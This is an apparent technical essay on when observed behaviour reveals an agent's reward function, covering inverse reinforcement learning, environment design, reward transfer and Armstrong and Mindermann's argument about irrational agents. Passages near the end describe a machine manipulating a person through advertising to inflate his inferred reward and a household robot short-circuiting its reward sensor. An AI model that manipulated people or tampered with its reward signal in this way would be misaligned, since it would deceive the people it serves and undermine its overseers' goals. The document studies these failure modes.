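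The observer still doesn't know the level of the two rewards, so they cannot tell an agent that wants x from one that dreads y. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and links can form chains. When actions have deterministic outcomes, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when these chains connect all the states. In the two-button environment, x and y are linked through s, but neither is linked to the end state. A third button that ended the episode immediately would add that link. The observer could then work out R(x) itself from the ratio of presses of a to presses of that button.

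When outcomes are uncertain, the agent's choices reveal its reward function only if it also has enough control over those outcomes. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues give an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, no action gets the agent there sooner, so it chooses at random, just as it would if all states were equally good.

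The state-only assumption can help when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. A program trained to imitate the original gait failed completely. The ant did learn to crawl using a reward learned by Fu and colleagues' method, whose guarantee relies on state-only rewards and deterministic outcomes.

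If the agent does care about its actions, the state-only assumption leads to the opposite error from the zero anchor. Suppose the twin is the agent's real reward, so the agent likes pressing a. The observer will attribute the presses to x, switch to b after the rewiring and lose the 1.8 that the agent would have had from a. Unlike an anchor, the state-only assumption can conflict with the data. Cao and colleagues observe that it generally imposes more equations than there are unknown values, so the equations may have no solution. For example, if two buttons lead to the same state and the agent prefers one of them, it must care about the buttons themselves.

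### Deadlines and discounting

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues allow rewards to depend on actions, but assume that the agent has a known deadline and that its rewards do not change over time. Suppose x and y lead back to s, and the agent keeps pressing buttons until time runs out. On the last press, an agent that wants x presses each button half the time because it has no time left to collect anything there, whereas an agent that likes button a still presses it 86 per cent of the time. Earlier presses show how much the agent cares about what follows.

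Even then, one ambiguity remains. The agent is in s on every other step, so adding 0.9 to every reward in s and subtracting 1 from the rewards in x and y does not change its choices. Breaking the alternation removes this ambiguity, for example by adding a button that keeps the agent in s.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues turn this into a condition on a graph whose points are state-action pairs and whose arrows show which pair can follow which. They assume that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and that the agent can get from any pair to any other. With a long enough deadline, behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop in the graph. A single pair that can follow itself is enough, because it forms a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what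 a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

This method relies on the agent planning for the same deadline that the observer assumes. If the agent does not know that time is running out, it will keep pressing a for the sake of x, and the observer will conclude that it likes the button.

All these calculations also use the discount factor, γ. Suppose rewards depend only on states and y is worth 0. The observed presses then imply that x is worth 2 if γ = 0.9, or 3.6 if γ = 0.5. An agent with either combination presses a 86 per cent of the time. Lengthening the corridors so that x and y are three steps away instead of one lowers this to 81 per cent for the agent with γ = 0.9 and to 61 per cent for the agent with γ = 0.5. An observer who assumes the wrong γ will mispredict the effect of the delay, even if they are right that rewards depend only on states.

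Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because an observer cannot infer it from choices alone. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that the observer can infer it from choices if they restrict the rewards in certain ways and the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct. This replaces an assumption about the discount factor with assumptions about rewards and beliefs. Cao and colleagues offer a way to rely less on such assumptions by watching the agent pursue the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment.

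## Observing an agent in several environments, and when ambiguity is harmless

Swapping the wires in the two-button environment distinguishes an agent that wants x from one that likes button a, which no number of presses before the swap could do. An observer who watches the same agent in several environments can therefore learn much more about what it wants. Ambiguity is sometimes harmless even when the observer sees only one environment, because some uses of a reward give the same result whichever candidate the observer picks.

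### Designing environments to measure rewards

Amin and Singh first imagine an observer who has complete control over the transitions and sees the agent's optimal policy in every environment they set up. The agent's rewards depend only on states. To find the agent's favourite state, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. If the agent stays in x, and moves to x when it starts in y, it likes x at least as much as y. One environment tests every pair at once and eliminates half the candidates, so a few rounds leave a single best state. The observer then finds the worst state in a similar way.

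The observer then compares every other state with these two. In each of those states, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. If the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, the gamble has an expected reward of p per step. The observer can choose p so that each of the agent's choices halves the range of possible rewards. For example, if a state's reward is 0.3, the agent accepts a gamble with p = 0.5, which shows that the reward is at most 0.5. It then refuses one with p = 0.25 and accepts one with p = 0.375, which puts the reward between 0.25 and 0.375.

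These searches also run in all states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the observer learns the agent's reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which is the most that optimal behaviour can reveal.

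Few observers have this much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Under their rule, the observer keeps track of all the rewards that still fit the agent's behaviour and picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of them, whatever the agent does. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible plan if the observer may use more environments than that plan by a logarithmic factor.

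In a maze example, a second layout shows that the agent cares about square y as well as square x. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, from which the observer learns something about how the two rewards compare.

### Two environments can be enough

An agent that follows the softmax rule reveals more in each environment, so the observer may need only two. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the environments. Every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in both must satisfy

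R(s, a) = log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)]

R(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The reward is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s)

There is one equation for each state and action, and the observer knows the right side of each. The unknowns are the 2|S| soft values of the states in the two environments.

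Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. The environments differ enough if, in every solution of the same equations with 0 on the right side, at least one of V₁ and V₂ has the same value in every state. Any two solutions of the original equations differ by a solution of the equations with 0 on the right, so the observer then knows the soft values in one environment up to a constant, and the reward follows from them.

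This condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into one that a computer can verify. They write the equations as a matrix with a row for each state and action and a column for each unknown value. The rank of the matrix is the number of equations that add new information. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot reach 2|S|, the number of unknowns, because adding a constant to the reward shifts all the values without changing any choice.

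A maze with 100 squares and four moves per square gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values, and the observer needs 199 of these equations to be independent. The other 201 equations provide a check. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained by some reward, but with two environments there may be no single reward that explains both policies. If there is none, the observer knows that the agent's reward changed or that the agent does not follow the softmax rule. Passing the check does not prove that the assumed rule is right, since an agent can have the same unknown bias in both environments.

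The two-button environment cannot pass the rank test, because the agent has a real choice only in s. Each wiring therefore gives one equation for four unknown rewards. Before the swap, the presses show that

R(s, a) + 0.9R(x) − R(s, b) − 0.9R(y) = 1.8

Afterwards, an agent that wants x presses b 86 per cent of the time, so

R(s, a) + 0.9R(y) − R(s, b) − 0.9R(x) = −1.8

Adding the equations shows that the agent likes both buttons equally. Subtracting them shows that it values x at 2 more than y. If the observer restores the wire from a to x and makes b end the episode immediately, the agent's presses show that x itself is worth 2. To find out how much the agent likes or dislikes pressing buttons, the observer needs a fourth environment in which the agent can choose how often to press, for example one where b leads back to s.

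Changing the discount factor can work as well as changing the wires. Suppose the observer watches a second agent with the same reward but γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the agents want x, the impatient one presses a only 73 per cent of the time, because x lies a step away, but if they like the button, both press it 86 per cent of the time. Rolland and colleagues show that observing agents with two known discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the actions differ enough in where they lead. The same condition determines whether one agent's behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on states.

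With finite data, the size of the difference between the environments also matters. About 80 presses by each agent would typically be enough to notice the difference between 86 and 73 per cent. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89, it would press a only a quarter of a percentage point less often than the first, and the observer would need more than 160,000 presses by each. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies and transitions can dominate the result when the equations are barely independent. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank is very sensitive to such errors, so an observer who has only estimated the transitions needs a stricter test.

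### Variables the agent cannot influence

Some rewards cannot be determined from behaviour, however many environments the observer uses. For example, suppose a street vendor decides each morning whether to stock umbrellas or sunglasses. An observer can learn from the vendor's choices how much better it is to have umbrellas than sunglasses in the rain, but not whether the vendor enjoys rainy days, because the vendor cannot affect the chance of rain. Adding 5 to the reward of every rainy day, whatever the vendor stocks, leaves all the choices unchanged.

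Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that if the environments contain such a variable, observing any number of experts cannot identify the reward, even up to a constant. Moving the vendor to a wetter town doesn't help, because the vendor can't influence the weather there either. The problem is common in economics, where researchers study decisions that depend on customer demand, stock prices or the spread of wildfires.

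Amin and Singh's all-powerful observer avoids this problem by giving the agent control over everything, including the weather. An ordinary observer could instead let the vendor choose between the two towns, since that choice affects how much rain the vendor sees.

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict the possible rewards in advance. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, such as sales and hours worked. Having fewer features makes their weights easier to identify. If the list leaves out the weather, the observer has assumed that the vendor does not care about rain for its own sake.

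### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics laboratory can quickly change an object's weight, but each new demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose environments so that a reward that works in all of them can be learned from as few demonstrations as possible.

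They assume that the expert follows a softmax policy with a known level of noise and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If the response is strong, a few demonstrations will be informative about that part. If the policy doesn't respond, as with potential shaping, demonstrations in that environment will never reveal that part.

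The algorithm first takes a demonstration in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It needs this estimate because the strength of the expert's responses depends on the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that should give the most information about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and updates its estimate.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the largest regret in any of the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, and adding redundant environments does not slow it. If the observer kept cycling through all the environments, the guarantee would weaken with each environment added, because the observer would keep returning to ones with little left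 to reveal. An environment outside this set may bring a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that loss.

In one experiment, a simulated expert navigated 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Without the warm-up, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret as 100 demonstrations with the mazes taken in turn, but the guarantee does not apply to this version. The version with the warm-up caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations, so the warm-up seems longer than necessary.

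The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares.

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used sets of ten randomly generated environments. Choosing between the environments made no difference when all ten revealed the same parts of the reward, and mattered most when they varied widely. After 100 demonstrations, the largest loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for choosing environments without the warm-up, 0.14 for choosing with it, 0.20 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.24 for inferring the reward from just one. The experts followed the assumed rule exactly, which human demonstrators will not do. Villin and colleagues show that departing from the rule adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

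### Transferring a reward from one environment

Demonstrations often come from only one environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the ambiguity by assuming an anchor of the kind economists use, and study the estimation errors that remain. Estimating the reward in the first environment and then planning with it in the second passes any error in the first step directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the largest effect of one kind of error, the failure of the first estimate to satisfy its own Bellman equation.

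Both methods were tested in a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The anchor was the reward for giving no treatment. With few demonstrations, solving the equations together instead of in two steps reduced the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-step method gave poor estimates of patients' prospects but still led to nearly the same treatments. The improvement would therefore matter to someone estimating the value of a treatment policy, but hardly at all to someone who only wanted to choose one. A wrong anchor would cause errors in both methods, because they arrive at the same answer with unlimited data.

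### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a general way to decide whether an ambiguity matters for a particular use. They describe a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, such as the softmax policy for that reward. Two rewards belong to the same class if they produce the same data, so the observer can learn at most which class the true reward is in.

A use is another function, g, which turns a reward into whatever the observer wants from it, such as the best policy in some environment. It also sorts rewards into classes, because it gives some of them the same result. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

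f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This means that every class of the data source fits inside a single class of the use. Similarly, knowing someone's town is enough to know their country, as long as no town straddles a border.

In the two-button environment, every reward in the true reward's class makes a worth 1.8 more than b. Button a is therefore best under all of them, and the ambiguity is harmless for choosing a button. After the swap, the best button differs between rewards in the same class. Button b is best under the true reward, but a is still best under the twin reward, which attaches the 1.8 to pressing a.

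Skalse and Abate show that the first result holds for both versions of the softmax rule, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For an optimal demonstrator, the result depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes every optimal action at least some of the time, all the fitting rewards have the same optimal policies, though they usually rank the other policies differently. If it may leave out some optimal actions, the fitting rewards can have different optimal policies, because a constant reward then fits too.

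The framework can also compare data sources. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour and usually choose the better one, with softmax noise in their choices. From unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch, including those with one step or none, an observer learns the exact reward of every transition that can occur. Without the noise, the comparisons would reveal only how the stretches rank, which is not enough to choose between gambles.

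Two data sources are more informative together than either is alone if each rules out reward functions that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources leave similar ambiguity about the reward function in a fixed environment, and suggest adding data from other environments.

### Small changes and large errors

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another, even if the two are almost identical. Suppose the reward may depend on the next state, and the observer's candidate gives −1,000 for pressing a and landing in y. In the original environment a never leads to y, so this candidate fits the observed presses as well as the true reward does. Then the button wears out, and one press in a hundred leads to y. Under the candidate, the value of pressing a is now about −8, so a machine that uses it switches to b, although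 a is still much better. In an earlier theorem, Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transitions have changed, the rewards that fit the behaviour can take any values.

That argument needs rewards that depend on the next state, but a small change in the discount factor can cause a similar failure without them. Applying potential shaping to the true reward, with h = 1,000 in x and 0 elsewhere, gives a reward of 900 for pressing a and −998 in x. With γ = 0.9, the value of pressing a is 900 − 898.2 = 1.8, as before. With γ = 0.91, it is 900 − 908.2, or about −8, so the machine again switches to b.

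Both examples rely on enormous rewards that happen to cancel out in the original environment. If the observer can limit the size of the rewards in advance, a small enough change in the environment can cause only a small loss, though a large change, such as swapping the wires, can still cause a large one. The theorems concern the worst reward in the class, but a learning algorithm biased toward modest rewards may never select it. Whether the reward it does select transfers well depends on whether that bias suits the agent, which cannot be determined from the original data.

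### Predictions that do not need the reward

Economists ask a similar question about counterfactuals, their term for predictions of behaviour under changed conditions. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues worked out which counterfactuals the data can identify even though the reward remains ambiguous.

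Suppose, for example, that the softmax agent now loses 1 unit of reward each time it presses a. Under every reward function that fits its earlier behaviour, the advantage of a falls from 1.8 to 0.8, so an observer who knows the size of the penalty can predict that the agent will press a 69 per cent of the time. In general, if two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, subtracting the same penalty from both leaves that difference unchanged, so the agent's predicted choices are still the same under both.

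The observer can forecast the effect of a fixed charge but not of a proportional change, although both change only the rewards. If someone doubles whatever the agent gets in *x*, an agent with the true reward will press *a* 97 per cent of the time. An agent with the twin reward gets nothing in *x*, so it will still press *a* 86 per cent of the time.

When a prediction is not identified, the observer can still try to limit the loss from a wrong guess. Villin and colleagues cite recent work by Lazzati and Metelli on selecting rewards that are robust to the remaining ambiguity. One robust approach is to minimise the largest possible regret. Suppose the observer has narrowed the candidates to the true reward and its twin, and someone swaps the wires. A machine that always presses a loses 1.8 if the agent wants x, and one that always presses b loses 1.8 if the agent likes button a. A machine that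 tosses a coin loses 0.9 on average in either case. This halves the largest expected loss, though the observer knows no more about what the agent wants.

### Why route planning works

The Google Maps model, which Rawat and Rust credit to Barnes and colleagues (2024), shows that an ambiguous reward can be useful. It succeeded by improving route recommendations, which can be good even if the reward does not describe exactly what travellers want.

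Route planning is a favourable case because the model recommends routes on largely the same roads as the observed trips. Suppose a model wrongly adds five minutes to every road into a town centre and takes five minutes off every road out of it. This error is a form of potential shaping. If the model does not discount later parts of a journey, the two errors cancel on any route that passes through the centre. Every route that ends there seems five minutes longer, so the model still recommends the right one. The same reasoning applies to any starting point and destination, including combinations that do not occur in the data.

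The ambiguity starts to matter when the town builds a new road into the centre. If the model scores the new road correctly but still adds the false five minutes to the old ones, it will send drivers along the new road even when an old one is up to five minutes better. No earlier trip could have revealed the error. The model avoids it only if it scores all the roads by features such as distance and traffic, and travellers weigh those features the same way on the new road as on the old ones.

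## When the agent's rationality is unknown

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its wants into actions, either by choosing optimally or by following the softmax rule. People don't reliably do either. They forget, put things off and misjudge risks, often in regular patterns that random noise doesn't describe. Suppose a man presses button a every time. An observer who doesn't know how well he chooses must use the same presses to infer both what he wants and how good he is at getting it.

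Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is never enough to separate an agent's reward function from its rationality. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, but this argument rests partly on a conjecture that critics dispute.

### A person as a planner and a reward

In their model, a person is a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A rational planner maps every reward function to an optimal policy for it, while a short-sighted planner maps it to a policy that neglects later consequences. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. As before, the observer knows the policy and the environment exactly.

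Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds for the planner that turns every reward function into π. An observer who assumed that the man was optimal could conclude that a was worth at least as much to him as b, but that conclusion doesn't follow without an assumption about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann use this planner, which they call indifferent, in the first of three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. The other two are built from a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action the person's policy π takes in each state and 0 for any other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, produces π from R_π. An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, produces π from −R_π.

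The table applies these pairs, and two others, to the man who presses a. The last column shows what a machine would press if it optimised the inferred reward on his behalf.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward (0 where not listed) | Machine presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants x and chooses well | optimal | 2 in x | a |
| He wants nothing | indifferent | 0 everywhere | either |
| He likes doing whatever he does | greedy | 1 for pressing a | a |
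| He dislikes doing whatever he does | anti-greedy | −1 for pressing a | b |
| He dreads x and always picks the worst option | anti-optimal | −2 in x | b |

A machine that optimises R_π copies the man, including his mistakes, so it does no better than a program trained to imitate him. The zero reward gives it no guidance, and either of the last two rewards makes it work against him if he wants x.

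### Why more environments do not help

Swapping the wires distinguished an agent that wants x from one that likes button a, but it can't separate the agents in the first and last rows of the table. After the swap, b leads to x, so a man who wants x and chooses well moves to b. A man who dreads x and always picks the worst option moves there too. If someone restores the wires and adds a third button that ends the episode immediately, both men go back to a.

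To see why this always happens, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

in every environment, so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) never make different predictions. Amin and Singh's all-powerful observer, who can build any environment, would fare no better. If the agent always picks its worst option, their search for its favourite state ends at the state it likes least. The indifferent planner survives every experiment too. One can list what the man would do in every possible environment, treat the list as a single large policy, and apply the first theorem to it.

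The same problem remains with noisy choices if the observer knows only that the agent follows the softmax rule with some β, which might be negative. A man with a reward of 2 in x and β = 1 presses a 86 per cent of the time, and so does a man with a reward of −2 in x and β = −1. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) met this ambiguity in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which scores how strongly a system pursues a given goal. The score is how much better than random guessing the softmax rule predicts the system's choices, using whichever β works best. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, out of a possible 0.69, and so does a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the second mouse's score negative by checking whether it gets more cheese than a random mouse would. That check relies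 on the convention that doing well by a goal counts as pursuing it.

The ambiguity extends to manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes the man switch from a to b. He may have chosen well both times, and the advertisement made him want y. Or he may want x throughout, and the advertisement impaired his judgement. Both explanations fit everything he does, with and without the advertisement. As Armstrong and Mindermann show, a machine that controls the advertising and tries to maximise his reward may then manipulate him even if it assigns the first explanation a very low probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, and the machine can replace a want that yields a reward of 1.8 when satisfied with one that yields 1,000, manipulation has an expected value of about 10, against 1.8 for leaving him alone.

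### No policy is safe for every reward

An observer who cannot tell what someone wants might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever that person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well such caution can work for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum signal. If the robot bakes cakes instead, it cannot rule out that the cake signal is false and the shower signal is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, whose planners may distort their wants just as a faulty sensor distorts a reward.

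The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Let J_R(π) be the expected long-run reward of policy π under R, and let M and m be the highest and lowest values of J_R over all policies.

1. Reversing the reward reverses the value of every policy, so π is worth −J_R(π) under −R.
2. The best policy under −R is therefore the worst one under R, and its value under −R is −m.
3. The regret of π is M − J_R(π) under R, and −m + J_R(π) under −R.
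4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

Now let R be the permitted reward with the widest gap between M and m. That gap is the largest regret any policy can have under any permitted reward, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half that amount.

In the two-button environment, suppose every reward lies between −2 and 2. The gap between the buttons is largest when pressing a and reaching x are worth 2 each, while pressing b and reaching y are worth −2 each. Button a is then worth 3.8 and button b −3.8, so choosing the wrong button loses 7.6. Tossing a coin loses 3.8 on average, both under this reward and under its reverse, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

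*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the idea to smaller sets of possible rewards. It measures the share of the attainable value that a policy loses, and proves that this loss is at least half in the worst case if the set contains a suitable reward and its reverse, even if the two are in different units. For example, if only one of two states is worth anything and the machine does not know which, it can do no better than alternate between them.

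These bounds are for the worst case and don't depend on how likely each reward is. If the observer is 99 per cent sure of the reward that favours a, and gives its reverse the remaining 1 per cent, the expected loss from pressing a is only 0.076. Whether that figure can be trusted depends on the observer's grounds for being 99 per cent sure.

### Two theorems about simplicity

Scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

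Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program must contain nearly the whole record. A common way to turn complexity into probabilities is to give an object of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

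Complexity depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as one likes. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a few simple operations on planners, rewards and policies:

- applying a planner to a reward to get a policy
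- turning a policy into its indifferent planner, or into the reward R_π
- attaching the zero reward to a planner, or the greedy planner to a reward
- reversing both the planner and the reward

Chains of these operations turn any pair that fits π into each of the degenerate pairs. A language is "reasonable" if, for some small c, each chain adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program, and so does reversing a pair on its own. In most standard languages, the greedy planner needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and keeps the best.

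Proposition 7 says that in a reasonable language the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits π, and call its complexity K.
2. Apply p to R. The result is π, because the pair fits.
3. Turn π into its indifferent planner and attach the zero reward. This gives the first degenerate pair.
4. The whole chain has added at most c bits, so the complexity of the new pair is at most K + c. No fitting pair has a complexity below K, so the new pair is within c bits of the minimum.

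The same steps work for the other two degenerate pairs, with R_π in place of the indifferent planner.

The pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) (Proposition 8). Negating both p and R adds at most c bits of complexity. Negating them again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so the two complexities differ by at most c bits.

How much these propositions show depends on the size of c. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) objected that the number of pairs that count as near-simplest grows exponentially with the constant, so being among them may mean little. The objection still applies to the final version. Suppose c is 200 bits, perhaps a line or two of code. That is tiny compared with a program that describes a whole person, but under the usual weights, a pair 200 bits longer than another is less probable by a factor of about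 10⁶⁰. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, Occam's razor could still pick it out from degenerate pairs 200 bits longer.

Proposition 8 is harder to escape in this way, because reversing both the planner and the reward need not add any bits. Engineers often write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and the two kinds of program are equally long. An observer who found such a program in someone's head would still need to know whether its numbers measured what the person wanted or wanted to avoid. If one version were a few bits shorter, the difference would come from the programming language and wouldn't be evidence of what the person wanted.

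### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

To show that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their Conjecture 9, that a sensible pair (one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational) is not close to the minimum complexity. They argue for this informally instead of trying to prove it, because defining "sensible" precisely would come close to solving the whole problem.

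The argument starts from the detail that a sensible pair has to contain. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A sensible planner must include this bias, known as anchoring, and its exact strength in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under each one the person makes either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step.

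This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture is about whether it is more complex than other pairs that fit. Those pairs also have to reproduce everything the person does, including the effect of the digits on the price of chocolate. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by computing what they want and then applying their biases, it already contains the sensible pair. A search for the simplest explanation would then find that pair first, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs built from it.

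Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Choosing one pair therefore requires somebody to choose one of these conflicting judgements. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their own values.

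This is a better argument, but it may not show that the extra information is large. A complete policy already includes what a person would say about their own mistakes, because saying it is behaviour. The policy lacks an instruction to believe the statements made under particular conditions. That instruction might be long, or it might take only a few hundred bits, about as many as it takes to construct the degenerate pairs. Nobody has written it down, so we don't know how the two compare.

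The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, without success. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it treats every choice as what the person wanted, and someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. The failed search is only weak evidence that no simple rule exists, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

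Some critics reply that the argument proves too much, because the same construction works in physics. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. One could instead start from a void and add a single law under which everything happens as it did. That law could be a program that computes every event from the real laws and initial conditions, so this degenerate explanation is only slightly more complex than the real one. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

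The comparison confirms that being nearly the simplest explanation is not enough, so the case against Occam's razor depends on the conjecture or on Proposition 8. But the ambiguity is less of a problem in physics, because both explanations give the same forecasts. The split between laws and conditions matters only for questions about what would have happened under other conditions, and physicists can often answer those by setting up such conditions and watching the result. A machine meant to do better than the person it is helping must constantly separate that person's wants from their mistakes, and it cannot check whether it has done so correctly by observing more behaviour.

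The simplest explanation of a person may also not be the one we want a machine to act on. For example, a woman who says she wants to quit smoking but buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke and say otherwise to please her family, or she may want to quit and keep failing. Even if the first explanation were simpler, many people would not accept it as proof that a helpful machine should buy her cigarettes.

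### Limiting time and limiting planners

Some degenerate pairs are slow to run, which suggests penalising running time as well as length. To use R_π, the greedy planner has to check whether the man would take each available action, and each check runs the program for his whole behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent planner runs that program only once. They also show how to speed up the greedy planner by adding a few lines that recognise R_π and do what the man would do. This shortcut assumes that the planner can inspect the reward's program as well as its output.

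Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still get around this requirement. One could divide the states into two groups by some simple rule, use the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner with R_π in the other, and adjust the division until the overall planner and reward were about equally complex.

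Restricting the possible planners directly is more effective. Suppose the observer knows that the man is either optimal or greedy, and that his reward for each button and state stays the same. When he presses a, he may be an optimal planner who wants x or a greedy one who likes the button. If he moves to b after someone swaps the wires, he cannot be greedy. If the list of planners is short enough, the observer can therefore identify both the planner and the reward by watching the man in more environments, except for the ambiguities that remain even when the planner is known. The list must not contain both a planner and its negative, and the observer cannot learn from behaviour that the list contains the right planner.

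Most research takes this route. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, list methods that allow for impatience, short-sightedness, limited reasoning, mistaken beliefs and aversion to risk. They doubt that any such list will be complete, since people show all of these failings at once, and many others. They instead train a program to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the reward, so they don't have to write down a planner. In simulated robot tasks, the program inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were arbitrarily bad.

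Known rewards can reveal a person's planner, even one that works against what the person wants. If an observer pays people to reach y and they press a, the observer learns that their presses lead away from what they want. This assumes that they want the money and would act on their other wants in the same way. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise requires that the new behaviour come from the same source as the examples. It therefore covers tasks like those in the training data, but nobody has training data from people whose deepest wishes are already known.

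### Scoring a goal by how well behaviour serves it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. She agrees that one can always invent a goal that rewards someone for doing exactly what they do. But she proposes to count a goal only if it is simple and the person serves it unusually well. In the version of her proposal that takes the person's beliefs as given, the score of a goal U for a policy π is

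score(U) = min K(π′) − K(U)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the minimum covers all policies π′ that achieve at least as much of U as π does. The inferred goals are those with the highest scores, or close to it.

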